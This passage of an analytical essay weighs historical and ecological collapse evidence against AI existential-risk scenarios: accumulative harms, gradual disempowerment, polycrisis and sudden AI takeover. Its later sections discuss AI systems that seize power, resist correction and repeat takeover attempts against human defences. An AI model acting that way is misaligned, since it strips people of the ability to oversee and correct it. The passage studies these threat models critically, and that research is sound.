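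Yet some places already had complex communities with several levels of predators about a million years after the extinction. Researchers have proposed several reasons why the wider recovery took much longer. The extinction may have left too few species to compete and diversify, or the heat and lack of oxygen may have continued. New disasters may also have interrupted the recovery. A few million years after the extinction, tropical surface waters warmed to more than 38 degrees Celsius, and the partial recovery then under way stopped.

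Some of these explanations involve continuing pressure rather than a fall below the recovery threshold, and the oceans did recover once the pressure eased. If an AI system were causing the pressure, people would need a way to stop it, which they could not learn from the fossil record.

By geological standards, the loss of ecosystem functions was reversible in all of these cases, and Twitchett points out that life eventually became more diverse than before the end-Permian extinction. But seven million years is more than twenty times as long as *Homo sapiens* has existed. People could not realistically recover that slowly, even if some survived to begin the process.

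## Collapse and recovery in human societies

A society can relearn a lost skill from a book or a neighbour, so it might recover within decades from losses that an ecosystem would need millions of years of evolution to replace. Like a food web, though, a society might become less able to survive a shock after long stress.

### Do states weaken with age?

*The vulnerability of aging states* (Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues, 2023) looked for this kind of weakening in the lifespans of premodern states. According to the website Resilience's *States have a shelf life of about 200 years* (2024), the researchers built a database of 324 states from between 2000 BC and AD 1800, and also used 291 societies from Seshat, a historical database. Resource's *Civilisations have a 200-year average lifespan* (2023) reports that they left out recent states, partly because modern states work in fundamentally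 different ways.

Researchers used survival analysis, which medical researchers use to work out how the risk of death changes with age. In the two databases of states they studied, lifespans cluster around 200 years. If a state were equally likely to end in any year of its life, very short lives would be the most common. The best-fitting curve had a risk that rose steeply for two centuries and then levelled off. The pattern was similar in Europe, the Americas and China, according to Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse* (2023). Tim Kohler, one of the researchers, said that droughts and other catastrophes are often "just triggers" whose effect depends on a society's internal condition.

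But short-lived states may be missing from the records. A state that lasted ten years may have left few traces, and historians may treat it as a rebellion. Wand (2024), in *A Bayesian Approach to Survivorship Bias in Historical Data Analysis*, tested a model in which the yearly risk never changes, but a state that lasts t years has only a 1 − e^(−μt) chance of entering the database. The lifespans a historian would see are then proportional to

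e^(−λt) × (1 − e^(−μt)).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that λ is 0.005 and μ is 0.01. About 22 per cent of all states would last less than 50 years, but only 7 per cent of the recorded ones would. The most common recorded lifespan would be about 110 years, even though no state had weakened with age. Wand's model fitted the first database about as well as the rising-risk model did, and fitted Seshat slightly less well. Wand offers this as a caution, not a refutation, but the ageing effect could be partly or wholly due to missing records.

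A state can end without collapsing. Its end can mean anything from a new ruling elite to the loss of government, writing and much of the population. In a simulation of Old World states, *Retrodicting the rise, spread, and fall of large-scale states* found that about 30 per cent broke down internally and growing neighbours annexed the rest. A state that falls to a stronger neighbour may not have lost any resilience.

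*The Age of the State and Sociopolitical Destabilization* cites Japan and Germany after the Second World War as evidence that countries with a long history of statehood rebuild more successfully than new ones, though both had American help.

Yearly records of a society's activity might show whether it was weakening, which dates alone cannot. *Loss of resilience preceded transformations of pre-Hispanic Pueblo societies* (Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues, 2021) used tree rings to count how many trees maize farmers in the American Southwest felled for building each year. Between AD 500 and 1300 these societies went through five transformations, in which building slumped and people often changed where they settled and how they built. Before four of the five, the autocorrelation and variance of tree-felling rose, as they should when recovery from small disturbances slows. The researchers estimated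 a probability of about 0.4 per cent that such a series of rises in autocorrelation would occur by chance. Harvest conditions had sometimes been worse earlier in a period without bringing on a transformation, which also suggests that the condition of the society mattered.

The exception was the last transformation, when the entire remaining farming population left the Four Corners region in the late thirteenth century. The researchers found no clear loss of resilience beforehand and attribute the departure to external causes, including a severe change in climate. The most complete collapse in the series is therefore the one without the warning signs, which counts against the necessity claim. This evidence is weak, though, because the data for that period cover only a few decades and an earlier drought may already have weakened the villages. The other four results also need some caution, because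 the researchers examined only periods that ended in a slump, and Boettiger and Hastings showed that this kind of selection can produce false warning signs.

### Populations that had been through it before

Past disturbances can also make people more resilient. *Frequent disturbances enhanced the resilience of past human populations* (Riris, Silva and colleagues, 2024) compared 154 population downturns in 16 regions over 30,000 years. It estimated population from the number of radiocarbon-dated remains, assuming that larger populations leave more remains. Half of the downturns lasted longer than 98 years.

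For each downturn, they measured how well the population withstood the disturbance (resistance) and how far it had recovered by the end (which they call resilience, a narrower meaning than the one used so far). If b is the population at the start, x the lowest point and e the population at the end, then

resistance = 1 − 2|b − x| / (|b| + |b − x|)

resilience = 2|b − x| / (|b − x| + |b − e|) − 1.

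A population that fell from 100 to 60 and climbed back to 90 would score 0.43 for resistance and 0.6 for resilience. A score of 1 means no fall for resistance and a full recovery for resilience.

Populations with more frequent downturns scored higher on both resistance and resilience. Frequency accounted for 46 per cent of the variation in resistance and 29 per cent in resilience. Riris and colleagues speculate that downturns taught people about their land and encouraged them to share knowledge. Tropical forests may be a parallel case, since they regrew faster where past disturbances had been more frequent, according to *Recovery and resilience of tropical forests after disturbance*.

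The way Riris and colleagues measured frequency could explain some of this result. They numbered the downturns in each region in order, then divided each downturn's number by its length. A region's third downturn scores 60 per thousand years if it lasted 50 years, but 10 if it lasted 300. Shorter downturns therefore count as more frequent, and populations have less time to shrink during them. Later downturns also have higher numbers, so the effects of better farming or storage could look like a benefit of experience.

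The populations with many downturns are also a selected group, because a population that died out in its first disaster could not have had a second. Riris and colleagues also excluded studies that reported no downturns, so their data cannot show how a population with a long quiet history would have coped with a disaster.

Even if the effect is real, it may not carry over to a new kind of shock. Riris and colleagues mention the Norse settlers of Greenland, who came to rely heavily on seafood. This protected them when crops failed but made them more vulnerable to long-term cooling.

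The findings on states and populations are compatible, because a dynasty might become more fragile over two centuries while the farmers it taxed became better at surviving bad harvests. Together, the findings suggest that stress can either erode resilience or build it, so a history of hardship does not by itself show that a society was close to collapse.

### The Black Death

The plague that reached Europe in 1347 is one of the largest shocks a complex society has survived. By common estimates, it killed between a third and a half of Europeans in about five years. In one widely used reconstruction, England's population fell from about 4.8 million in 1348 to 2.6 million in 1351.

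England's institutions kept working after the Black Death. In 1351 Parliament passed a law to hold down wages, because surviving labourers were demanding more. Wages rose anyway over the following decades, and many survivors ended up with more land and better food than their parents had. The population took much longer to recover, because plague kept returning. A century later England had only about two million people, and it did not regain its pre-plague population until the seventeenth century.

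A famine killed perhaps a tenth of the people in parts of northern Europe between 1315 and 1317, and a cattle disease followed. Some historians think Europe was crowded and already in trouble when the plague arrived, while others think it was adjusting reasonably well. There is indirect evidence that hunger left lasting damage. *Childhood nutritional stress and later-life health outcomes in medieval England* studied 268 people who died between about 1000 and 1540. Among those who reached 30, people whose teeth showed severe hunger in childhood tended to die younger. Among those who died before 30, however, people with the same signs of hunger tended to live longer.

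The Black Death does not refute the claim that a catastrophe can become irreversible only after an earlier loss of societal resilience, because the outcome was not irreversible. If Europe had already weakened, the case shows that earlier stress followed by an enormous shock need not cause permanent collapse; otherwise, it shows that a healthy society can lose nearly half its people and carry on.

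The plague was also an unusual disaster because it killed people but left fields, mills and ships intact. Its severity varied by region, and ancient pollen suggests that farming shrank sharply in some areas but continued or even expanded in others. A disaster that destroyed equipment everywhere might be much harder to recover from, even if it killed fewer people.

### The end of the Late Bronze Age

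Around 1200 BC, several societies in the eastern Mediterranean broke down within about fifty years. The Hittite empire in what is now Turkey disappeared. Attackers destroyed Ugarit, a rich trading city on the Syrian coast. Most of the palaces of mainland Greece burned, and Greece then went without writing for about 400 years, probably because only palace clerks had used it.

A popular explanation for the Late Bronze Age collapse combines accumulated stress with several shocks. These societies traded grain and the copper and tin needed for bronze, so trouble in one could spread to others. Drought, earthquakes, revolts and raids by the groups now known as the Sea Peoples may each have left them less able to withstand the next shock. Some signs of strain predate the collapse. Builders strengthened the walls of Mycenae and Tiryns in the thirteenth century BC, and a Hittite letter describes a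 grain shipment as a matter of life and death.

Other evidence suggests a more sudden cause. Tree rings from central Turkey record an extreme drought from around 1198 to 1196 BC. Several failed harvests in a row could have emptied the granaries of a state that had been managing well. The dates of most other events are uncertain by decades, so archaeologists often can't tell whether raiders caused a city's fall or came from places that had already collapsed. Some object to the word "collapse" because many farming villages carried on after the palaces had gone.

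The palace states could have been fragile despite their wealth and power. *Apparent Strength Conceals Instability* (Lawson and Oak, 2014) models factions that choose between accepting a state and rebelling against it. In the model, a little discontent is usually harmless, but it can bring the state down suddenly once enough political inequality has built up. The state is least stable when its leaders are at the height of their power. Lawson and Oak lacked precise data to test the model, so it shows only that such fragility was possible.

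The Late Bronze Age is therefore a plausible example of the one-route claim, in which a loss of resilience followed by a trigger causes a collapse. Comparing it with the Black Death doesn't show that the loss of resilience explains the different outcomes, because the shocks were so unlike each other.

Some nearby societies also survived the collapse. Egypt lost power but kept its government and its writing, and the Phoenician ports in what is now Lebanon kept trading. When the Greeks began to write again, they adapted the Phoenician alphabet.

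### No collapse has been global or permanent

Many regions have recovered from disaster with help from places that escaped it. When the western half of the Roman empire fell apart in the fifth century, the eastern half lasted another thousand years and preserved much of the empire's learning. Individual peoples have disappeared, including the Norse in Greenland, but no known collapse has affected every civilization at once or stopped people elsewhere from building new ones. Optimists argue from this record that humanity would probably recover from a future collapse too. Haydn Belfield wrote about how collapse, recovery and existential risk are connected in *How Worlds Collapse* (Centeno, Callahan and colleagues, 2023).

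The usual reply is that a connected world may have no unaffected neighbours. Martin Rees argues in *The Era of Global Risk* (Beard, Rees and colleagues, 2023) that travel, the internet and supply chains will spread a regional disaster around the globe. ÓhÉigeartaigh also cites Rees's warning that cities would quickly become uninhabitable if their power and food supplies failed. Kasirzadeh makes a similar point about AI harms. Manheim suggests in *The Fragile World Hypothesis* that a certain type of complexity could itself become an existential risk.

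This reply weakens the optimistic argument but doesn't show that a global collapse would be permanent. It would be permanent only if every region fell too far to recover alone and none could help the others. Connections between regions also carry aid, and a region that depends less on trade might keep going. ÓhÉigeartaigh considers human extinction "a very high bar" even for several disasters combined, though a permanent collapse with survivors would take less to cause.

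People also disagree about what would count as recovery. *Fruit-picking as an existential risk* notes that the term has no standard definition and proposes one based on regaining a level of technology just short of what a civilization needs to destroy itself. Most past collapses took farming kingdoms back to farming villages, whereas survivors of a modern collapse might have to rebuild industry to reach that level, after their ancestors had used up the most accessible coal and metal ore. But they would inherit vast amounts of refined metal and possibly some instruction manuals.

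Another weakness is that only survivors can study history. If humanity had already suffered a permanent collapse, there would probably be no historians to record it. Any living historian would therefore find no such collapse, whether the chance had been one in two per millennium or one in a thousand, so its absence is poor evidence that the risk is low. Regional recoveries are better evidence, because historians could have observed regions that never recovered. But after a regional collapse, unlike a global one, neighbours were often available to help.

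### Networks that fail together

Dependence between systems can make a failure abrupt as well as widespread. Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues (2009), in *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks*, modelled two networks that depend on each other, such as power stations and the computers that control them. Each station is paired with one computer, and each works only if its partner works and it is still connected to the main body of its own network. One failure can therefore cut off others, whose partners then fail and cut off still more.

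Suppose that the links are random, that each station or computer has k links on average within its own network, and that a fraction p survives the first shock. The fraction still working at the end, P, satisfies

P = p(1 − e^(−kP))².

For a single network that depends on nothing else, the equation is the same without the square. With four links each, the results are as follows.

| Lost in the first shock | Still working, single network | Still working, two interdependent networks |
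|---|---|---|
| 30% | 65% | 56% |
| 38% | 55% | 37% |
| 39% | 54% | 0% |
| 70% | 9% | 0% |

The single network shrinks gradually and fails completely only when the first shock removes 75 per cent of it. The interdependent pair appears to keep working until the loss reaches about 38.6 per cent, then fails completely. This sudden failure resembles the collapse in Roopnarine's food webs.

Connecting two networks that used to work separately would therefore count as an earlier loss of resilience. But the calculation doesn't support the claim that an irreversible catastrophe requires such a loss, since a shock that removes 80 per cent would ruin the separate networks too.

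A few highly connected hubs help hold a single network together when failures are random. They are much less useful when two networks depend on each other, because a hub may rely on a poorly connected partner and fail with it. Buldyrev and colleagues found that this makes interdependent networks more vulnerable when their links are spread very unevenly, so a design that protects a single network can weaken an interdependent pair.

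The model leaves out repair, which makes it too pessimistic about real infrastructure. In September 2003 a cascade of failures cut off electricity across almost all of Italy, but engineers restored it within about a day. This would have been harder if the failures had also destroyed equipment. Engineers would also have some chance to stop a cascade while it spreads, because in the model a cascade just past the threshold goes through many stages before everything fails. A larger first shock leaves fewer stages.

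Real networks rarely depend on each other completely. A hospital with its own generator, for example, can run for a while without the grid. Weaker dependence can make a collapse gradual rather than sudden, according to a paper by Parshani, Buldyrev and Havlin cited in *Modeling and Analysis of Cascading Failures in Interdependent Cyber-Physical Systems* (2018). Backup generators and manual controls are therefore useful even if they replace only part of the normal service.

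### Where societies differ from ecosystems

Some differences between societies and ecosystems make permanent collapse less likely than the food-web models would suggest, and others make it more likely.

| In human societies | Likely effect |
|---|---|
| People store food, fuel and spare parts | Harder to ruin, until the stores run out |
| People plan ahead and reorganize | Harder to ruin, if they have enough warning |
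| People copy skills from neighbours and books | Faster recovery, if the knowledge survives somewhere |
| People choose what to rebuild first | Faster recovery, if they can cooperate |
| Distant places share suppliers, software and power grids | Easier to ruin, because one fault can affect them all |
| An opponent can study people's defences and adapt | Easier to ruin and harder to rebuild |

Nobody has measured the net effect of these differences. The first four probably explain why people recover so much faster than ecosystems, but all four depend on some part of society still working, since stored grain, for example, is little use if nobody can transport it.

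Historical evidence about natural disasters is least helpful when there is an intelligent opponent. An enemy, unlike a drought, can learn about people's wells and poison them. It can also return after a defeat. In 1520 the Mexica, the people who ruled the Aztec empire, drove the Spanish commander Hernán Cortés out of their capital, Tenochtitlan. Cortés returned the next year with a huge army of local allies and 13 ships built for the lake around the city. His forces cut off the city's food and water and captured it after a siege of less than three months, and the Mexica never regained their empire.

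The conquest is a difficult case for the claim that such a loss requires earlier erosion of resilience. Many of the empire's subjects and neighbours had hated it for a long time, so their hatred was not a recent loss of resilience. Smallpox struck the capital between the two Spanish attacks, but the Mexica had never had immunity to it. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites an estimate that introduced diseases killed 90 per cent of the indigenous population of the Americas. Historians still argue about how much disease, local allies and Spanish weapons each contributed to the conquest. The Mexica were one people in one region, and their descendants survived, so the case is closer to permanent disempowerment than to extinction.

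## Scenarios in which AI weakens society gradually

Kasirzadeh describes a scenario in which AI first divides a society, leaving it unable to work together, and an attack then causes it to collapse. Cortés similarly defeated the Aztec empire partly because many of its subjects already hated it.

Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis starts from risks that researchers usually consider serious but survivable, such as disinformation, mass surveillance and job losses. Many researchers call these social or ethical risks and study them separately from existential ones. Kasirzadeh argues that they can add up, with each harm weakening the institutions that would otherwise contain the next, until even a modest trigger could start failures that spread between the economy, politics and the military.

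### A perfect storm in 2040

Kasirzadeh sets her scenario in 2040, when AI assistants run much of daily life and even mirrors and refrigerators are online. She calls it "the perfect storm MISTER", after the initials of the harms in it.

In one scenario, convincing fakes and personalized propaganda are everywhere, and people who are manipulated once become easier to manipulate again. Criminals break into household devices and link them into networks that can attack power grids, and small private laboratories use AI to develop deadlier pathogens. Democracies and dictatorships both monitor their citizens, who start to censor themselves even when no one is watching. Privacy largely disappears, and AI systems single people out unfairly.

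In one scenario, automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and few new ones have replaced them. Governments have failed to provide an adequate basic income, partly because companies resisted the taxes to pay for it. The richest 0.1 per cent control more than 70 per cent of the world's wealth. The world economy has split into American-led and Chinese-centred blocs with separate technology and financial systems.

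In this scenario, an AI-driven cyberattack then hits power grids on three continents at once, and billions of people lose electricity. Financial markets crash and riots follow. After years of disinformation, people are too divided to restore order together. Small errors in AI systems grow and spread to hospitals and communications. Governments are too busy with their own crises to organize a global response, and regional conflicts turn into larger wars.

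### Where recovery is supposed to fail

In this scenario, harm accumulates over years (the press), and then an attack hits the grids (the pulse). Society fails to recover because governments can no longer coordinate.

That explains why the crisis gets worse but not why it would never end. Countries could restart their own grids without a global plan, and wars eventually stop. Kasirzadeh writes only that recovery would be extremely challenging and that irreversible collapse would be a real possibility.

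It is also hard to tell from the scenario how much the erosion matters, because the trigger is so large. A simultaneous attack on the power grids of three continents might do terrible damage even in a society with full employment and honest news. To isolate the effect of erosion, Kasirzadeh would need to imagine the same attack on a healthy society and explain why that society recovers.

Some of the harms aren't erosion in the strict sense either, because they are new dangers, not lost defences.

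| Harm | What people lose | Part in the final crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulation | Shared ways of checking facts | Divides people and slows the return of order |
| Insecurity | Little, since most of the dangers are new | Leads to the attack on the grids, though the pathogens play no part |
| Surveillance | Trust in government and open debate | Adds to the distrust |
| Economic disruption | Jobs and an integrated world economy | Makes the crash worse |
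| Rights violations | Privacy and free expression | No separate step |

The growing threat is therefore the harm that contributes most to causing the attack, while the loss of defences matters mainly afterwards. In Sienicki and Sienicki's formula, the growing threat raises P(C), the chance of a catastrophe, and the loss of defences lowers Q, the chance of avoiding a permanent outcome after a catastrophe.

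### One route among others

Kasirzadeh's paper as a whole is more modest than her definition of the hypothesis, which seems to cover every existential risk from AI when read alone. She allows that there may be other paths to existential catastrophe and recommends centralized international controls on the most advanced AI to prevent a sudden catastrophe, in addition to wider monitoring of accumulating harms. It would be odd to prioritize those controls if she thought sudden catastrophes could happen only to weakened societies.

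She argues that there is no inherent reason to think her hypothesis less plausible than that of a sudden catastrophe. Even if that is true, it doesn't show that the two are equally likely.

An obvious objection is that humanity has recovered from past collapses. Kasirzadeh replies that in today's interconnected world, trouble in one region can quickly become global, as COVID-19 did. But the pandemic is a poor example of permanent damage, because world output fell in 2020 and passed its pre-pandemic level in 2021.

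The reply is also hard to reconcile with Kasirzadeh's scenario. If the world had split into two blocs with separate technology and finance, one failure should be less likely to bring down both. She avoids this problem by having the attack hit three continents at once.

She also considers the objection that accumulating harms are too complex to predict. She answers that the complexity is realistic and that monitoring could reveal when society is approaching a critical threshold. Early-warning signals have a poor record in lakes and beehives, which is a reason for caution about relying on such monitoring.

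### Losing influence without a disaster

*Position* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), the conference version of *Gradual Disempowerment*, describes a loss that might involve no blackouts or riots.

Their argument begins with the premise that institutions serve people partly because of voting and consumer choice, and partly because institutions have always needed people. A company needs workers and customers, and a government needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Even a selfish ruler has some reason to keep people healthy, educated and fairly content, because the state stops working if too many refuse to cooperate.

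AI could remove companies' and governments' need for human workers. A company that replaces its staff with cheaper AI can undercut one that doesn't, and a government that automates its army and civil service may gain an advantage over its rivals. Those that hold back risk losing out to those that automate, so people could lose their importance even if hardly anyone wanted that.

Oil-rich states offer a rough comparison. A government funded by oil needs taxpayers less, and many such governments give their citizens little say. But Norway was already a democracy when it found oil, and it has remained one. Institutions that people build while they have leverage may survive for some time after they lose it.

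Kulveit and colleagues argue that losses in the economy, culture and politics can reinforce each other. Economic power influences public opinion and political decisions, and cultural changes affect how people vote and spend. For example, people who lose their jobs have less money to support a newspaper or a political campaign. The companies that gain from automation can then face less opposition when they lobby against taxes or restrictions.

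The permanent loss of human influence is itself the catastrophe, so no sudden shock is necessary. The electricity could stay on throughout. Society might even recover from storms and power cuts faster than it does today, because AI systems would make the repairs. Ordinary measures of resilience could therefore improve while people were losing influence.

### Could people take their influence back?

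Kulveit and colleagues think the loss of influence could be "effectively irreversible". Sienicki and Sienicki point out that handing decisions to AI doesn't by itself make the loss permanent. People may keep the right to overrule the systems, the ability to replace them, and institutions that can change the arrangement. An argument that the loss would be permanent has to explain how people would lose all three.

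One explanation is that the usual ways of regaining power work only for people whom others need. A strike has no force if the strikers have lost their jobs to machines. Refusing to pay tax puts little pressure on a government that gets its revenue from AI companies, and protesters won't win over an army of drones. Competition is another obstacle, since a country that returned to human workers and officials might fall behind its rivals.

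How convincing these scenarios are depends on whom the AI systems obey. If they obey people, the danger is that a small, selfish group gains extreme power, which the rest of the population might reverse if it still had enough votes or allies. If the systems don't obey people, the loss is permanent because they resist correction, which accounts of AI takeover also assume.

A third possibility is that each system obeys its owner, but competition between the owners leaves nobody in control of the overall result, as in an arms race. Kulveit and colleagues' argument is strongest in this case, because it requires neither a tyrant nor a rebellious AI. Competition makes the result hard to reverse but not impossible, since countries have sometimes limited arms races by treaty.

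*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a reply to the original paper, asks whether people could deal with the problems as they arise. It also questions whether handing decisions to AI is necessarily bad. People can be selfish and incompetent, so an AI system that shared their goals might handle complex problems better and give them more effective control. The reply's guess is that this kind of catastrophe is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

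Some critics also expect AI advisers to warn people before they give away too much power, while they can still vote to change course. That seems reasonable as long as the advisers are honest and the votes still count. The hard case is one in which each step looks sensible and the advisers warn people only after voters have lost most of their power.

### Harms that weaken the response to other harms

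*A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025) describes how ordinary AI harms could lead to several kinds of existential catastrophe. A polycrisis is a set of crises that make each other worse. Under this model, AI will cause several kinds of harm, these harms will do much more damage together than they would separately, and the combined damage could be an existential catastrophe.

An invented example illustrates the second claim. Suppose a cyberattack on a hospital and a disease outbreak would each kill 100 people if they happened separately. If they happened in the same week, the hospital couldn't treat the sick, and 500 people might die.

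Bales suggests four ways in which AI harms could leave society less able to respond to others. Rising inequality can create conflict that weakens the state. Dealing with one emergency uses up the money and staff needed for the next, as when COVID-19 left British hospitals with little spare capacity. Rich people have the most power to act but may have the least reason to, because they can protect themselves with private hospitals and gated communities. Disinformation makes it harder for people to agree on what the problem is.

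Bales starts by assuming that no single group dominates the world, that change is slow enough for people to follow, and that no AI agent has unlimited ambitions. These assumptions rule out a sudden takeover at first, so any takeover has to develop out of the damage from more ordinary harms.

Bales sees three ways a polycrisis could lead to existential catastrophe. A small group could gain lasting control, people could hand most decisions to AI systems, or AI systems could seize power. The handover resembles gradual disempowerment, and Bales accepts that it could also happen without a polycrisis.

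The takeover route is the most relevant to the debate about erosion. Many people doubt that an AI system will be both capable enough to take over and eager enough to try, but Bales argues that it would need less capability and less eagerness if society were already damaged. AI systems might already hold much of the power in such a society, and people would be slower to notice a takeover attempt and organize against it, so an attempt that would fail against a healthy society might succeed.

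Concentrated power may also be easier to capture. Bales mentions a suggestion that the Spanish found it easier to conquer large parts of South America, where power was concentrated, than North America, where it was spread among many groups. If a few AI-run institutions came to make most decisions, society would lose a similar protection.

The model deliberately leaves out most beneficial effects. Bales recognizes that a dramatic AI accident might lead to better regulation and so reduce other harms, but concentrates on cases where harmful interactions dominate. Bales aims only to show that a catastrophic polycrisis is plausible enough to deserve more study.

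### Resistance and repair

Jedlička thinks Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. both treat people too much like onlookers. When technology threatens their way of life, people discuss what it means and organize against it. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023, partly to demand limits on AI.

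Countries also differ in their laws, economies and politics. Jedlička expects the European Union, the United States and China to adopt AI in different ways and at different speeds. If so, some societies might learn from the mistakes of others before it is too late.

If enough people expect AI to escape human control, they may restrict it before it is able to, preventing what they feared. Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for the point at which expectations about advanced AI disrupt society enough to redirect AI development.

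Jedlička is a little unfair to say that Kasirzadeh includes only feedback that makes things worse. The line for accumulating risk in Kasirzadeh's diagram zigzags, and she explains that the zigzags represent possible local recoveries. She also asks how anyone could tell when society's self-correction is about to fail. But she doesn't say how large the recoveries might be, or why the trend would still be towards greater fragility. In her discussion of surveillance, when citizens resist, governments respond with more surveillance and democracy becomes weaker.

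A calculation with invented numbers shows why repair matters. Suppose that AI harms add 3 points of damage a year, and that people repair some share of the accumulated damage each year. A society with more than 50 points out of 100 could not survive its next crisis.

| Share of damage repaired each year | When damage passes 50 |
|---|---|
| None | Year 17 |
| 5% | Year 35 |
| 10% | Never (it levels off at 30) |
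| 10% at first, falling as damage grows | Year 51 |

In the last row, the rate of repair falls in proportion to the remaining resilience, reaching 5 per cent when damage reaches 50. A society that would have been safe with steady repair fails, though much later than one that repairs nothing. Jedlička objects that the gradual accounts leave out repair. Kasirzadeh and Bales would reply that repair gets harder as the damage grows. Both could be right, and the outcome depends on rates that nobody has measured.

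Resistance doesn't always succeed. Jedlička acknowledges that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived. The screenwriters won contractual limits on the use of AI, but the studios still needed them. The textile workers faced employers who could replace them with machines and cheaper labour. This contrast suggests that people have to act before they become replaceable, which supports Kulveit and colleagues.

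A civil war between supporters and opponents of AI would itself weaken a society in the way the accumulative hypothesis describes. Jedlička accepts that failed resistance may strengthen the existing order and that some paths may still end in disempowerment. The critique gives good reasons to expect a more turbulent future than the gradual accounts suggest, but it doesn't estimate how much less likely a catastrophe becomes.

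### A formal model of disempowerment

*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (Sahoo, 2026) tries to quantify the decline. It proposes that governments rush to deal with visible crises and neglect prevention, and that AI systems designed to capture attention make this worse. In this account, experts who could plan ahead leave or move to emergency work. Governments then hand more decisions to AI, which leaves officials with even less practice at making them.

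Let C be people's capacity to challenge and change what AI systems recommend. Let D be the share of decisions made without human deliberation, from 0 to 1, and let U be 1 if people's capacity goes unused and 0 if they use it. Then

C next year = C × (1 − 0.08D − 0.09U).

In Sahoo's model, people rely on AI more as their own capacity falls, so each loss speeds up the next. If AI makes every decision and people's skills go unused, capacity shrinks by 17 per cent a year and halves in less than four years. Sahoo also assumes a threshold below which rebuilding capacity would cost more than institutions are willing to pay.

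In Sahoo's simulations, capacity reaches that threshold after about 18 years. Standard safeguards, such as a formal process for challenging AI decisions, delay this to about 25 years, and protected budgets for prevention delay it to about 38. Only a much larger set of reforms, including requirements for human deliberation on major decisions, allows capacity to recover.

However, the equation can't show that the loss is irreversible, because nothing in it can make C rise. The part in brackets is never more than 1, so any lasting delegation leads to decline. The simulation in which capacity recovers must therefore include something this equation leaves out. Real governments can hire and train people, so a fair test of irreversibility would have to include hiring and training.

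The rates are also uncertain. Sahoo bases the 8 per cent partly on studies of outsourcing and partly on a reported skill loss of 10 to 15 per cent a month among people who rely on AI. Losing 10 per cent a month would mean losing about 72 per cent a year, so it is unclear how this supports a rate of 8 per cent. One source for the 9 per cent is a paper called *No temporal decay in verbal short-term memory*, which, judging by its title, is poor evidence that institutions forget.

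Sahoo tries other values, from 3 to 15 per cent for delegation and from 2 to 15 per cent for disuse. Across these ranges, capacity could halve in two to 14 years if delegation is full and skills go unused. Sahoo reports checking the model against historical data on institutions, but no government has yet handed over its decisions to AI on the scale the model assumes.

### What each account depends on

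None of these accounts depends on the necessity claim, that an irreversible catastrophe requires an earlier loss of resilience.

| Account | Version of the claim it needs | Main steps without measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Kasirzadeh | One-route: erosion followed by a trigger can cause permanent collapse | How fast harms build up, where the threshold is, and why no region would recover |
| Kulveit and colleagues | None, because there is no shock | How far institutions serve people because they need them, and when the loss becomes permanent |
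| Bales | One-route, and for takeover the likelihood claim: erosion makes success more probable | How much the harms worsen each other, and how much easier a takeover becomes |
| Sahoo | None, because there is no shock | How fast governments would lose capacity to AI, and how fast they could rebuild it |

Kasirzadeh acknowledges that accumulating risks are hard to quantify and proposes computer simulations as a next step. Simulations would help show which assumptions matter most, but they would need realistic rates of damage and repair. Researchers could estimate some of these rates from smaller cases, such as how quickly hospitals restore manual procedures after a cyberattack, but it would be much harder to estimate whether the damage would be permanent.

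Newer work extends the idea of accumulation without filling these gaps. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) applies it to how repeated conversations with AI systems affect users. It presents its scenario as an illustration, not as evidence that every system follows such a path.

Neither Kasirzadeh nor Kulveit and colleagues try to show that a well-functioning society would be safe from a very capable AI system, and Bales sets aside the most dangerous kinds of AI at the start.

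## Scenarios in which AI takes power suddenly

Bales, Kasirzadeh, and Kulveit and colleagues all concentrate on AI systems that people could resist, at least at first. The argument that no earlier loss of resilience is needed starts with an AI system that is far more capable than people and has goals that conflict with theirs. If the gap in capability is wide enough, such a system would defeat even a resilient society.

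Kasirzadeh calls this kind of abrupt catastrophe "decisive", and Ord's *The Precipice* describes a well-known version. Ord argues that humans' mental abilities let them control the fate of chimpanzees, and that an AI system better than humans at almost everything could gain the same control over humanity. It wouldn't need robots at first, since history's most powerful dictators relied on other people's obedience rather than their own strength. Ord's rough personal estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI over the next century was about one in ten, the highest he gave for any single risk.

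### Predicting the winner without predicting the moves

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute compare humanity to a person playing chess against the best computer program. The person can't predict the program's moves but can be sure of losing. They argue that people likewise shouldn't feel safe just because they can't think of a way for AI to defeat them.

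The comparison with chess is partly reasonable, but it makes the argument hard to test. Chess programs have beaten people in many games, whereas no AI system has ever fought a civilization. Chess players also start with equal forces. Even the best program will lose to a competent player who starts with enough extra pieces, and people currently have a large advantage over AI because they run the power stations, factories and armies. Whether intelligence could overcome that advantage depends on how much more intelligent the AI is than people, and on how much of that control people give up.

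In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne divide the argument that AI will destroy humanity into two premises: that AI systems will become extremely powerful, and that such systems will destroy humanity. They then describe four ways humanity might survive. Scientific barriers or a worldwide ban on the research could stop AI from becoming extremely powerful. If such systems did emerge, their goals might make them harmless, or people might reliably detect and disable the dangerous ones.

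None of the four survival stories relies on a society resilient enough to survive the attack. This is because Cappelen and colleagues define "extremely powerful" AI systems as those with the capabilities needed to threaten humanity's survival, so a system that a healthy society could withstand wouldn't qualify. Resilience still matters, because it raises the level of capability an AI system would need, but this effect is only implicit in the first premise, that AI systems will become extremely powerful.

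The fourth way to survive, catching dangerous systems in time, gets harder if those systems keep trying to take power. Suppose, for illustration, that a healthy society has a 99 per cent chance of defeating each takeover attempt. After 69 attempts, the chance that at least one has succeeded is 50 per cent. If erosion lowers the society's chance of defeating each attempt to 95 per cent, it takes only 14 attempts. Erosion brings defeat sooner, but even the healthy society eventually loses unless its defences improve. They might well improve, since people would learn something from each failed attempt. Cappelen and colleagues suggest using AI accidents as an opportunity to ban more powerful systems.

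### Why a defeat might be permanent

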